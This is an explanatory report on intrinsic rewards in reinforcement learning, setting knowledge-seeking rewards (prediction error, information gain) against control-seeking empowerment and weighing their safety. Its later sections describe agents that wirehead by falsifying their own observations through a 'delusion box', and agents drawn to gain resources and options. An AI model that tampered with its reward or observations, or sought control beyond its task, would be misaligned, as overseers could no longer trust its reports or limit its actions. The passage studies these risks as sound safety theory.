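# Knowledge-seeking and control-seeking rewards in AI agents, and how safe each is

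## The two kinds of reward and how they are computed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations, to increase the expected sum of future rewards. Designers usually base the reward on performance at a task, such as the score in a game or a robot's distance from a target. An intrinsic reward depends on the agent's own observations, actions or beliefs rather than on success at an assigned task.

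Researchers have proposed many intrinsic rewards. Some are knowledge-seeking, which means they reward the agent for learning or for encountering things it failed to predict. Others are control-seeking and reward the agent for being in a position where its actions can determine what happens next. Both can keep an agent active when nobody has given it a task. They differ in what the agent keeps doing once it knows its surroundings well, and this causes much of the difference in their safety.

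### Why task rewards are not enough

Intrinsic rewards are useful in practice because task rewards are often rare. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the example of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player moves between rooms and collects keys and torches. The agent gets a reward only when it finds an object or reaches the exit of a room. An agent that acts more or less at random almost never completes the long sequence of actions that earns the first reward, so it can't learn which actions were good. A designer can write extra rewards by hand for the steps along the way, but according to the survey, these often produce unexpected errors and usually require expert knowledge of the task. An intrinsic reward doesn't require that knowledge, and the agent can receive it at every step.

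Most designers simply add the two together. In a later survey, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the standard form:

total reward = α × intrinsic reward + β × task reward

The designer chooses the weights α and β, and either may be zero. When β is zero, the agent pursues only the intrinsic reward. The effect of a given intrinsic reward on behaviour is clearest in this case, because the task reward has no influence.

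### Entropy, divergence, mutual information, capacity

The rewards compared below are all computed from a few quantities in information theory, measured in bits. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely.

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is the average number of bits that it takes to learn how a random event X turned out:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

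A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a random choice among four equally likely pictures has 2 bits. An event with two outcomes, one 90% likely and the other 10%, has only 0.47 bits, because guessing the more likely outcome is usually right.

An agent's beliefs, in this literature, are the probabilities that it assigns to different hypotheses about the world. When evidence comes in, Bayes' rule turns the old probabilities into new ones. The divergence between them (in full, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far they moved, with θ standing for a hypothesis:

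D(new ‖ old) = Σ new(θ) log₂ [new(θ) / old(θ)]

If the evidence changed nothing, the divergence is zero. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) interprets the divergence as the number of bits of information the agent has gathered about its environment.

Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable carries, on average, about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains after seeing Y. If X and Y are independent, seeing Y does not reduce the uncertainty about X, and the mutual information is zero. Mutual information is symmetric, so Y provides as much information about X as X does about Y.

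Suppose now that X is a signal that somebody sends and Y is what arrives at the other end. How much information gets through depends partly on how often the sender uses each signal; a sender who always transmits the same one conveys nothing, however good the line. Channel capacity removes that dependence. It is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing signals could achieve:

C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

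Capacity is therefore a property of the line, whatever anyone happens to be sending over it.

### Three rewards for knowledge

Prediction error is the simplest of the knowledge-seeking rewards. The agent keeps a model that gives probabilities for the next observation o, given the history h and the action a, and the reward is large when the model gave the actual observation a low probability:

prediction error = −log₂ p(o | h, a)

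An observation with probability one half yields 1 bit, and one with probability one in a thousand yields about 10 bits. Agents that run on neural networks often use the distance between the predicted and actual next states instead. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) gives this version.

The idea goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose paper *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) describes a controller that earns reward whenever its world model's predictions are wrong. He expected the process to regulate itself. As the model learned, its errors would shrink, and so would the reward. The controller would then get "bored" (his word) and turn to parts of the world it could not yet predict.

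The same paper points out that in an environment with real randomness, the model never stops making errors, so the controller keeps seeking out whatever is unpredictable, even though there is nothing there to learn. Researchers now call this the noisy TV problem, after the image of a curious agent stuck in front of a screen of static (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021, *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*). Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward the controller for improvements in the model's reliability rather than for the model's errors. He tested this in a simulated world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random, and the model's error on the learnable part fell up to ten times faster than under random search.

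Bayesian surprise gets at the distinction more directly, because it looks at the agent's beliefs and ignores how improbable the observation was. The definition comes from Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*:

Bayesian surprise = D(beliefs after the observation ‖ beliefs before it)

Itti and Baldi give a case in which Bayesian surprise differs sharply from prediction error. Suppose an agent is weighing two hypotheses and sees something that had a probability of one in a thousand under each. Prediction error is then about 10 bits, but Bayesian surprise is zero, because the observation favours neither hypothesis and the agent's beliefs don't change. For the same reason, they note, a display of randomly coloured pixels soon stops being surprising, even though no frame of it is predictable.

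An agent can compute Bayesian surprise only after the fact, and to choose actions it needs a figure in advance. Information gain is the Bayesian surprise that the agent expects from an action, averaged over the observations that might follow:

information gain = I(Θ; O | h, a) = H(Θ | h) − H(Θ | O, h, a)

Θ is the unknown truth about the environment, and O is the observation the agent has yet to make. The formula gives the expected drop in the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. It comes from the statistics of experimental design, where it ranks experiments by how much one can expect to learn from them; *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) credits it to Lindley in 1956. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) gives a short proof that the average divergence equals the expected drop in entropy for a learner that applies Bayes' rule exactly. Several papers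 instead use "information gain" for the divergence that one actual observation produced, which this report calls Bayesian surprise.

According to *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010), Schmidhuber's group rewarded an agent for this kind of change in belief in 1995. *VIME* (2016) extended the method to agents with neural-network models by adding the divergence to the task reward. The main practical obstacle was that a large model's exact new beliefs usually can't be calculated, so *VIME* approximates them. This matters later because proofs about ideal knowledge-seeking agents concern the exact quantity, while experiments nearly always use a stand-in.

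### Empowerment

The main control-seeking reward has a separate origin, in research on artificial life. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, went looking for a utility function that would suit any organism in any environment, and that a designer would not have to rewrite for every task. They had noticed that very different creatures strive for positions from which they could do many things. A high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates, a person with money can take up more activities, and a good player of Othello keeps many moves available. Their proposal was to treat the agent's body and surroundings as a communication line. The agent "sends" a sequence of n actions, the world transforms it, and the agent "receives" whatever its sensor reads n steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that line:

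empowerment = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S)

Here S is the later sensor reading. If a hundred different actions lead to the same reading, empowerment is zero. If the agent can reliably produce either of two different readings, empowerment is 1 bit. Klyubin and colleagues sum up the maxim as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

In their first experiment, an agent on an endless grid can step to any of the four neighbouring squares or stand still. It can reach 61 different squares in five steps, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, wherever it starts. A box that cannot move blocks some paths, and empowerment near it drops to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box, empowerment nearby rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now choose the box's final position as well as its own. This rise disappears if the agent's sensor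 does not register the box, even though the agent can still push it, because the formula counts only influence that the agent can detect through its own sensor. An empowerment-maximiser therefore has no incentive to cause or avoid effects that it will never perceive, including effects on people.

In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) splits the quantity into the variety of outcomes the agent can bring about and its reliability in doing so. An agent among many random events sees varied outcomes but doesn't control them, so it gets no reward from the noise.

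Empowerment also concerns what the agent could do, not what it does. To find it, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, suggest imagining the agent's body without its controller and examining all the movements the body could make. Some later work, including that of Caron and colleagues, drops the maximum and measures how much information the agent's actions carry under the policy it actually follows. This quantity is effective empowerment. A person who holds the only key to a building and never uses it has high empowerment over the door but no effective empowerment.

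### Three devices

A small example separates the four rewards. It uses three imaginary devices, and each device is, for the moment, the agent's whole world.

A sealed box holds either a cup or a key, and the object never changes. The agent gives the cup a probability of 90 per cent and the key 10. At the next step the lid opens, whatever the agent does. Before it opens, the information gain is the entropy of those beliefs, 0.47 bits. If the object turns out to be the cup, the agent's probability for it goes from 0.9 to 1, and the Bayesian surprise is log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. If it turns out to be the key, the surprise is log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits. Weighted by their chances the two figures average to 0.47, as they must. Prediction error gives the same pair of numbers here, because the agent's probability for each object was also its probability for seeing that object. After the first look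 every later look pays nothing under any of the knowledge-seeking rewards. Empowerment is zero from beginning to end, since no action affects what the agent sees. (The stipulation that the lid opens by itself is necessary. An agent that was free to open the box or leave it shut could bring about two distinguishable results, and that choice alone would be worth 1 bit of empowerment, with anything at all inside.)

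The second device is a screen that shows one of four patterns at random at each step, each with a probability of one quarter. The agent knows these probabilities, so its prediction error is 2 bits at every step. Bayesian surprise and information gain are zero because no pattern changes the agent's beliefs about the screen. Empowerment is also zero because the agent cannot influence the screen.

The third example is a console with four buttons. Each button brings up a different picture, and the agent knows which picture goes with which button. Once it has picked a button, it makes no prediction error and has nothing to learn. But it can choose among four different observations, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, at every step.

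| Device (all figures in bits) | Prediction error | Bayesian surprise | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed box, first look | 0.15 (cup) or 3.32 (key) | 0.15 (cup) or 3.32 (key) | 0.47 | 0 |
| Sealed box, every later look | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random screen, every step | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Known console, every step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Prediction error and information gain agree, on average, about the box and disagree about the screen, and a standard identity explains why. The prediction error that an agent expects from an action has two parts:

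H(O | h, a) = I(Θ; O | h, a) + H(O | Θ, h, a)

The left side is expected prediction error. The right side is the information gain plus the randomness that would remain even for an observer who knew exactly how the device worked. The box has no remaining randomness, so all 0.47 bits are learnable. The screen's 2 bits are all remaining randomness, so nothing is learnable. Prediction error includes both parts equally, so it measures learning only where there is no noise.

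### Knowledge runs out and control does not

Even if the agent does not know the console's wiring at the start, its reward for knowledge runs out after it has tried three buttons. Suppose it knows only that the four buttons bring up the four pictures in some order, and it treats all 24 possible orders as equally likely. Its first press has an information gain of 2 bits, pressing a second button gains 1.58 bits, and pressing a third gains 1 bit. The agent can then work out what the last button does without pressing it, so further presses earn no reward for knowledge. The gains add up to 4.58 bits, the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs.

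Empowerment, calculated from the agent's own predictions, rises instead as the agent learns. Before the first press, every button looks the same to the agent, so its empowerment is zero. It rises to 1 bit after one press, 1.58 bits after two and 2 bits after three, then stays there. So a control-seeking agent also has a reason to learn, but only until further learning would open no new options. After that, it receives a reward of 2 bits at every step for as long as it keeps the console.

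The ceiling on knowledge holds generally for an agent that applies Bayes' rule exactly to fixed facts. Over its whole life, such an agent cannot expect to gain more information than the uncertainty it began with. Caron and colleagues prove a similar result for learning agents, that rewards based on information gain converge to zero once the agent is certain enough about how its environment behaves. The ceiling has exceptions. A changing world keeps supplying new facts, an agent with an endless list of hypotheses may start with unlimited uncertainty, and a neural network that only approximates information gain may keep rewarding the agent for something it will never learn. Rewards based on prediction error have no such ceiling when the environment is noisy.

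Caron and colleagues point out that an intrinsic reward changes the problem the agent is solving, and that one that never fades can leave the agent with a final policy that isn't the best for the task. A reward for information gain largely fades by itself as the agent learns, but a designer who uses empowerment as a temporary aid has to reduce its weight.

A knowledge-seeking agent that stops earning reward in one place can move on to another, so it won't necessarily come to rest. In a toy world that Schmidhuber describes in his 2010 overview, every red box contains a new pattern that the agent can learn and every blue box contains noise. The best policy for an agent that earns reward by learning is to keep opening new red boxes. This is harmless in the toy world, but it is harder to say what such an agent would do if it could learn more from people or their property.

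### What would make either reward unsafe

In the safety literature, wireheading means getting reward by tampering with the reward itself or with the observations from which the agent computes it. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward whenever its camera shows a clean floor could tape a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with another goal, as people pursue money. In AI, the instrumental goals that worry people most are survival and resources, because they help with nearly any goal.

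Means and ends are unusually hard to separate in a control-seeking agent. In their 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues treat the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank and a person's bank balance as measures of the options open to each. An agent with a task might want money to finish it, but an empowerment-maximiser is rewarded for the options themselves, so anything that widens them within the period over which it computes empowerment raises its reward directly. A knowledge-seeking agent would need resources as a means of getting instruments and time.

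How safe each reward is depends on three questions. The first is whether the agent would deceive itself. Both families compute reward from what the agent observes, so an agent that could falsify its observations might gain reward by doing so, and the answer may differ between the two families. The second is whether the agent gets stuck on noise. In the screen example, prediction error fails this test and exact versions of the other three rewards pass, but agents that have to estimate those quantities from limited experience may do worse. The third is what the goal leads the agent to do to its surroundings and to people. The three devices can't answer this because none of them includes anyone besides the agent.

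## Theory: ideal agents that seek only knowledge

The strongest proofs about knowledge-seeking rewards concern ideal agents, which apply Bayes' rule exactly and plan without mistakes. No computer could run them, but they help distinguish a bad reward from bad learning. If even an ideal agent watches static forever, a better learning algorithm won't fix the problem, because static earns the most reward.

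### AIXI and its need for a teacher

The pattern for these agents is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives each one a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, so simple worlds start with more weight than complicated ones. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an input, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* splits into an ordinary observation and a reward. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards. Its forecast of the next observation is a weighted average of the forecasts of all the environments θ, where w(θ | h) is the weight of θ after the history h:

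p(o | h, a) = Σ w(θ | h) p(o | θ, h, a)

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, objects that AIXI is not fully autonomous because its rewards have to come from some "teacher" who defines the task. He adds that AIXI can settle into suboptimal behaviour. Leike (2016) proves this "good enough effect", as Orseau had called it, in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. In one environment, a familiar action pays half a point at every step, and the only alternative is a long excursion that pays almost nothing within the agent's effective planning horizon. AIXI tries the excursion a finite number of times, then stops for good. A second environment is identical until AIXI stops, but from then on exploring would lead to a full point per step. AIXI has no evidence that it is in the second environment, so it never tries the excursion again.

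### An agent that seeks improbable observations

Orseau's alternative removes the teacher. His knowledge-seeking agent keeps AIXI's beliefs and planning but ignores any reward in the input, and computes a utility of its own from the probability that it had given to what it sees. One version of the utility is −p(o | h, a), and another is −log₂ p(o | h, a), which is the prediction error defined earlier. Agents of this kind are entropy-seeking. Over a whole plan the logarithms add up, so the value of the plan depends on the probability of the entire future sequence of observations:

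value of a plan = expected value of −log₂ p(future | h, plan)

"Future" here means everything the agent will observe up to its horizon, the last step it takes into account. Some such limit is necessary because the total could otherwise be infinite.

Seeking improbable observations amounts to seeking knowledge when the world is deterministic, meaning that the same actions after the same history always produce the same observation. Suppose eight deterministic environments are equally likely. One action would produce a red light in four of them and a green light in the other four. Either result rules out half of the environments, so the action is worth 1 bit. Another action would produce red in seven environments and green in one. It will probably rule out only one environment, and it is worth 0.54 bits. An action that would produce the same result in all eight is worth nothing, but an agent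 that looks several steps ahead will still take it if it leads somewhere more informative. In total, the agent can expect to collect 3 bits, the amount needed to identify one environment in eight.

Reward-seeking agents face a dilemma between exploiting what they know and exploring for something better. Orseau said in the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013) that this dilemma disappears for a knowledge-seeker, for which "exploration is exploitation". In the excursion example, AIXI loses half a point of reward for every step it spends exploring. A knowledge-seeker has no such reward to lose, so it cannot conclude that its current reward is good enough to stop exploring.

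Orseau's main theorem is that the entropy-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a certain class of horizons. *AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2016) defines this to mean that, in every environment of a given class, the gap between the value of the best possible policy and the value of the agent's own policy shrinks to zero with probability 1. Here, the value is the agent's own utility, and the environments are the deterministic ones that a program can generate. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. It also doesn't rule out disasters along the way, because the policies are compared at each moment from wherever the agent has ended up. Aslanides points out that an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal, since no other policy could do better from there.

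### Why randomness breaks it

The restriction to deterministic environments is essential because the entropy-seeking agent can otherwise value observations that teach it nothing. Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and the agent considers the two equally likely. It gives heads a probability of 3/4 and tails 1/4, so it values the first flip at 0.81 bits. If the flip comes up tails, the agent knows that the coin is fair and has nothing more to learn from it. Yet it now values every later flip at 1 bit, more than it valued the first.

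This is the noisy TV problem in an ideal agent. Orseau conceded this problem in the interview and thought one could reasonably call it a form of self-delusion. Further learning would not help, because the agent's beliefs about the coin are already correct.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, repaired the agent by changing its utility to information gain. The new agent, which they call KL-KSA, is the information-seeking agent. Its value function compares what each environment predicts with what the agent itself predicts:

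value of a plan = Σ w(θ | h) · D( p(future | θ, h, plan) ‖ p(future | h, plan) )

D measures how much each environment's forecast differs from the agent's averaged forecast, and the sum weights these differences by how likely the agent considers each environment. A plan is valuable if the environments that the agent still considers plausible give different forecasts of what would happen. Aslanides derives this expression from the expected drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, so it is the information gain defined earlier, extended to whole plans.

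For the first flip, if the coin is fair, the departure is ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25), or 0.21 bits. If it has two heads, the departure is log₂(1/0.75), or 0.42 bits. The average is 0.31 bits. The entropy-seeking agent also valued the other half-bit, which is noise, but the new agent does not. Once tails comes up, the two-headed coin is ruled out, so the two forecasts in the formula are identical. Their ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero, and further flips are worth nothing to the new agent. This holds even if the agent is still uncertain about other things, as long as the coin is fair under every remaining hypothesis.

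### What the repaired agent can be shown to do

Orseau and his co-authors define the agent for any countable list of environments, including random ones, and any prior (the starting weights on those environments). They focus on the list of all computable random environments, with a prior like AIXI's. As with AIXI, the true environment must be on the list with a weight above zero. Leike notes that with an infinite horizon the value may be infinite, unless the agent discounts the future or starts with a finite amount of uncertainty.

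Under these conditions, the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. AIXI learns to predict correctly how well its own policy will do, but it may remain wrong for ever about actions it never takes. The value function suggests why the knowledge-seeker does better. No term in the sum can be negative, so the value of any plan is at least the weight of the true environment multiplied by the gap between the true forecast and the agent's. An agent with finite initial uncertainty cannot keep finding plans worth, say, a tenth of a bit for ever. Once no plan is worth much, the gap must be small for every plan, including those the agent never carries out.

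An agent can predict correctly without having identified its environment. Aslanides gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before then can refute it, and a list of all computable environments contains infinitely many such hypotheses.

The agent's indifference to noise follows from the value function, as the coin shows, but it applies only to noise that the agent already recognises as noise. An unfamiliar source of static may have a pattern, and the agent will watch it as long as some hypothesis that predicts a pattern remains plausible. The theory limits how much the agent can expect to gain from watching, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will ignore static at first.

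The third result is that the information-seeking agent avoids traps such as a pit where every action produces the same observation. Orseau explains in the interview that an agent whose goal was to predict all of its future observations could jump into the pit, because its predictions would then be perfect. The information-seeking agent doesn't jump because its reward comes from reducing its uncertainty. In the pit, all its hypotheses give the same prediction, so every later step would earn zero reward, and it would lose the chance to learn anything outside.

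This protection covers only traps that the agent recognises and that would end its learning. Suppose a door locks behind anyone who enters, and there is 1 bit to learn inside and 3 bits outside. An agent with a long enough horizon learns the 3 bits first and then walks through the door, for a total of 4, so it only postpones the trap. The agent also avoids only its own loss of information. If an action did irreversible damage to other people but left the agent free to keep learning, it would not count as a trap in this sense.

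### Running the agents in small worlds

The 2013 paper also reports that the agent behaved as expected in toy experiments. Aslanides ran a more detailed comparison for his master's thesis at the Australian National University. He used his program AIXIjs, which implements simplified versions of these agents in a web browser.

Aslanides used a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. One square held a dispenser that paid out with a probability of 75 per cent at each step. Each agent had 200 steps, looked six steps ahead and estimated the value of its plans from 600 simulated futures per decision. He ran each agent 50 times and measured the share of reachable squares it visited.

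To test the noise result, he put a square that emitted random symbols next to the agent's starting position. The symbols came from an alphabet so large that any one of them was less probable than anything the agent expected to find elsewhere. Both entropy-seeking agents, one for each version of Orseau's utility, stopped exploring and watched the square constantly. The information-seeking agent ignored it and explored normally. He built the world to defeat the entropy-seekers, so the run confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often an agent would meet such a source by chance.

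The maze without the special square is a fairer comparison. Aslanides gave the agents two kinds of belief, one in which the only unknown was which square held the dispenser, and another in which the agent had separate beliefs about every square. The figures are the average share of the maze visited after 200 steps, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Agent | Only the dispenser's location unknown | Every square unknown |
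|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.93 |
| Entropy-seeking, −p | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| Entropy-seeking, −log₂ p | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

When every square was unknown, the information-seeking agent was clearly ahead, and it had seen more than 90 per cent of the maze after 100 steps. The dispenser probably slowed the other agents. Its output is random, so even an agent that knows the odds has an average prediction error of 0.81 bits per step for as long as it stands there.

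The lower score in the first column has a different cause. Once the information-seeking agent found the dispenser, it had nothing more to learn. Every action was then worth exactly zero, and the program breaks ties at random, so the agent wandered aimlessly. In some runs it found the dispenser early and left much of the maze unvisited. This matters for the trap result because an agent with nothing left to learn has no reason to avoid traps. The agent in the theory might never reach that state because its list of hypotheses is endless, but an agent with a short list can reach it quickly.

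These worlds are tiny, and in each of them the truth was among the agent's hypotheses from the start. Aslanides also compared AIXI's simplified counterpart with the two entropy-seekers on average reward from the dispenser. AIXI's counterpart did significantly worse, even though it was the only one of the three trying to get reward, and Aslanides says he has no good hypothesis for why. Approximate agents can depart from the theory in ways that nobody predicted.

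### The prior, the list and the missing probability

All of these results depend on the agent's prior, and a bad prior can seriously harm a reward-seeker. Leike constructs a "dogmatic" prior that gives high weight to environments in which any departure from some fixed policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI with this prior follows the policy as long as it expects the policy to yield more than a small amount of reward, so it never discovers that departing from the policy would not have this result.

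An information-seeking agent would respond differently, because it has no external reward to lose and would learn something by finding out whether the threat is real. If it gives the threat a probability of 99 per cent, testing it is worth at least 0.08 bits. The agent will postpone the test while it can learn more elsewhere, but as those opportunities diminish, it has a reason to try the forbidden action. A bad prior therefore mainly delays a knowledge-seeker's learning rather than preventing it. This has mixed effects on safety, because the agent may also test a warning that an action is irreversible, and that warning may be true.

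A prior can also fail for a more technical reason. Some programs on AIXI's list stop producing output at some point, so the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, show that this can mislead an entropy-seeking agent even when nothing in the world is random except whether it ends. Their example has two equally likely environments and two actions:

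- Action α produces a 0 in one environment and a 1 in the other, so it would tell them apart. But it produces anything at all with a probability of only 0.1, and otherwise the world ends.
- Action β produces a 0 in both environments, with a probability of 0.5, so it can teach the agent nothing.

For α, the agent gives each symbol a probability of 0.05, and the entropy formula yields 2 × 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05), or 0.432 bits. For β it yields 0.5 × log₂(1/0.5), or 0.5 bits, so the agent prefers the useless action. Normalising the forecasts, or rescaling them to add up to 1, fixes this. The formula then correctly values α at 1 bit and β at 0. Leike and Hutter build this rescaling into their definitions of both knowledge-seeking agents.

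### How far a computer can approximate them

AIXI's weights depend on the length of the shortest program for each environment, which no algorithm can compute in general. The knowledge-seeking agents have the same problem. Leike and Hutter ask how close an ordinary computer could come for agents with a finite horizon. They show that policies within any chosen margin of the best are "limit computable", meaning that a program can keep revising its policy and eventually settle on one within the margin, though nobody can tell whether it has settled yet. Their method for finding exactly optimal policies also needs an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. They left open whether an easier method exists, but expected that none does.

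A real system that approximates the ideal agent always acts on a provisional answer of unknown quality. Even in Aslanides's small worlds, the information-seeking agent's computing time was noticeable, because it grows with the square of the number of hypotheses.

### Curiosity as a part of a reward-seeking agent

Later theorists mostly used information gain to keep AIXI from giving up exploration too early. Leike describes one such agent, BayesExp, designed by Tor Lattimore, who co-wrote the 2013 paper. At each decision, BayesExp calculates how much information the best exploring plan would yield. If that amount is above a threshold, the agent seeks information for its whole horizon, meaning the number of future steps that its discounting makes relevant. Otherwise, it acts like AIXI for one step and checks again. The threshold falls towards zero over time. Lattimore proved that the agent's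 average shortfall from the best policy also approaches zero, provided that its horizon grows more slowly than its age. Leike and Hutter then constructed a limit-computable version.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* presents the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, which decides at random whether to explore, with a higher probability the more information it expects to gain. As long as its horizon has a fixed bound, the value of its policy approaches the best possible with probability 1 in every computable random environment. This is a stronger guarantee than approaching the best value only on average over time.

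BayesExp spends a shrinking share of its steps exploring, and this share tends to zero, so an outside observer would see it turn into a nearly pure reward-seeker. But Leike's analysis suggests that an agent with guarantees like these can never stop exploring, because the world might change after its last exploration and it would have no way to notice. It has to keep trying actions that look bad, each time for long enough to see where they lead. This is risky if some mistakes are permanent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, 2020) proposes a more cautious agent called Mentee, which learns from a mentor and also explores with a probability that depends on expected information gain. In a simple environment where some mistakes could not be undone, Mentee did better than both earlier asymptotically optimal agents and its rather weak mentor.

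## Theory: agents that can falsify their own observations

The theory of ideal knowledge-seekers assumes that observations come from the world, so the agent can choose where to look but can't change what it sees. However, a robot may be able to cover its own camera, and a program may be able to edit files on the computer it runs on. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what ideal agents would do if they could rewrite their observations before receiving them. They considered four kinds of agent and concluded that only the knowledge-seeking one would keep looking at the real world.

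### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the agent's surroundings into two parts. The inner environment stands for the real world, and the delusion box sits between that world and the agent's sensors. Each step then runs as follows:

1. The agent sends out an ordinary action for the inner environment, together with a program for the box.
2. The inner environment responds to the ordinary action with a true observation.
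3. The box runs the program on the true observation and passes the result to the agent.

At the start, the program leaves observations unchanged, so the agent sees them accurately. At any step, the agent can replace it with a program that swaps two colours, blacks out the picture or shows the same picture forever. The inner environment cannot read the program, so it does not react to the tampering.

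The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to assign the box as high a probability as each argument requires. They also assume that nothing can damage the agent while it isn't looking, but drop this assumption later in the paper when they consider survival. The box is meant to represent any shortcut that a capable agent might find in practice, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

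### What the four agents do

All four agents learn by Bayes' rule and plan perfectly, as AIXI does. They differ in what they count as success and in how they weigh the future.

The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to replace that number with 1. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it would get honestly. Using the box is worth at least P × 1 per step. Leaving the box alone is worth r if the box exists, and Ring and Orseau generously allow the full reward of 1 if it doesn't. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

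P > P × r + (1 − P), which rearranges to P > 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the threshold is 2/3. An agent that earns 0.9 honestly has to be more confident, about 91 per cent, but the threshold stays below 1 as long as honest reward is less than perfect. An agent that earns 0.5 honestly would switch earlier, at 1/2, if it expected that reward whether or not the box existed and expected nothing from a failed attempt to use the box.

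This agent's program can change the reward and leave the agent's other observations intact, so the agent doesn't have to blind itself. Ring and Orseau compare the agent to a drug user who can still reason and take in information.

The goal-seeking agent earns a single reward of 1 when its observations match a pattern that counts as success, and the reward's value halves with every step of delay. Suppose the pattern is two observations long and the agent would need ten steps to reach the goal honestly. Faking the pattern is worth P × 2⁻² and reaching the goal honestly is worth 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent will use the box if P exceeds 2⁻⁸, or about 0.4 per cent.

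The prediction-seeking agent earns a reward of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation, the opposite of an agent rewarded for prediction errors. To predict the real world, it must learn how the world works, and each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses by weight. If the true environment started with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, learning it could take about 100 mistakes. But many possible environments contain a delusion box, and together they might have a weight of 2⁻⁴, so the agent needs only about 4 mistakes to conclude that it has one. It can then make the box produce the same observation forever and never be wrong again, though unlike the reward-seeker, it has to stop observing the real world to do this.

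Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent is an early version of the entropy-seeking agent, so in a deterministic world it tries to rule out as many environments as it can within a fixed number of steps. With the same illustrative numbers, a history that it writes for itself can reduce the total weight of the remaining environments to 2⁻⁴ at best, because all the environments with a box would have produced the same output and so can't be ruled out. Looking at the inner world can reduce the weight towards 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The agent therefore looks at the world, since it can gain about 100 bits there and only about 4 from the box.

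### Why the knowledge-seeker gains nothing

Orseau gave a simpler explanation in his 2013 interview with Muehlhauser. He said that rewards are easy to fake but "knowledge cannot be faked", because an agent that puts something into its own observations already knows what it put there. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property, but he wasn't completely sure.

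A short argument makes his explanation precise for information gain. If one agent runs a program in the box and an otherwise identical, honest agent leaves the box alone, the honest agent can work out what the program would have shown and take the same actions, and the inner environment will respond to both in the same way. The honest agent then has all the evidence that the tampering agent has, and perhaps more, so it can't expect to learn less about the inner world. This is an instance of the data processing inequality from information theory, which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Ring and Orseau don't use the inequality, but it holds for random worlds as well as deterministic ones, so it applies to the information-seeking agent that Orseau and his colleagues introduced two years later.

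The argument shows only that tampering brings no gain, not that it brings a loss. A program that swaps red and green destroys no information, so the agent would be indifferent to it. An agent with nothing left to learn would be indifferent even to blinding itself. It might start using the box by chance, like the agent that ended up wandering at random in Aslanides's maze. An agent that has just discovered the box also has a reason to try it, to find out how it works.

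Orseau's explanation also depends on what counts as knowledge. An agent that shuffles a pack of cards and looks at the result gains about 226 bits of information. A reward for learning fixed facts about how the world works gives no reward for this, because the order of the cards is random. But an agent rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about the current state of the world could keep collecting reward indefinitely by shuffling and looking again. It wouldn't be deceiving itself, since the order of the cards is real, but it would be rewarded for removing uncertainty that it had created.

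### How much the 2011 argument proves

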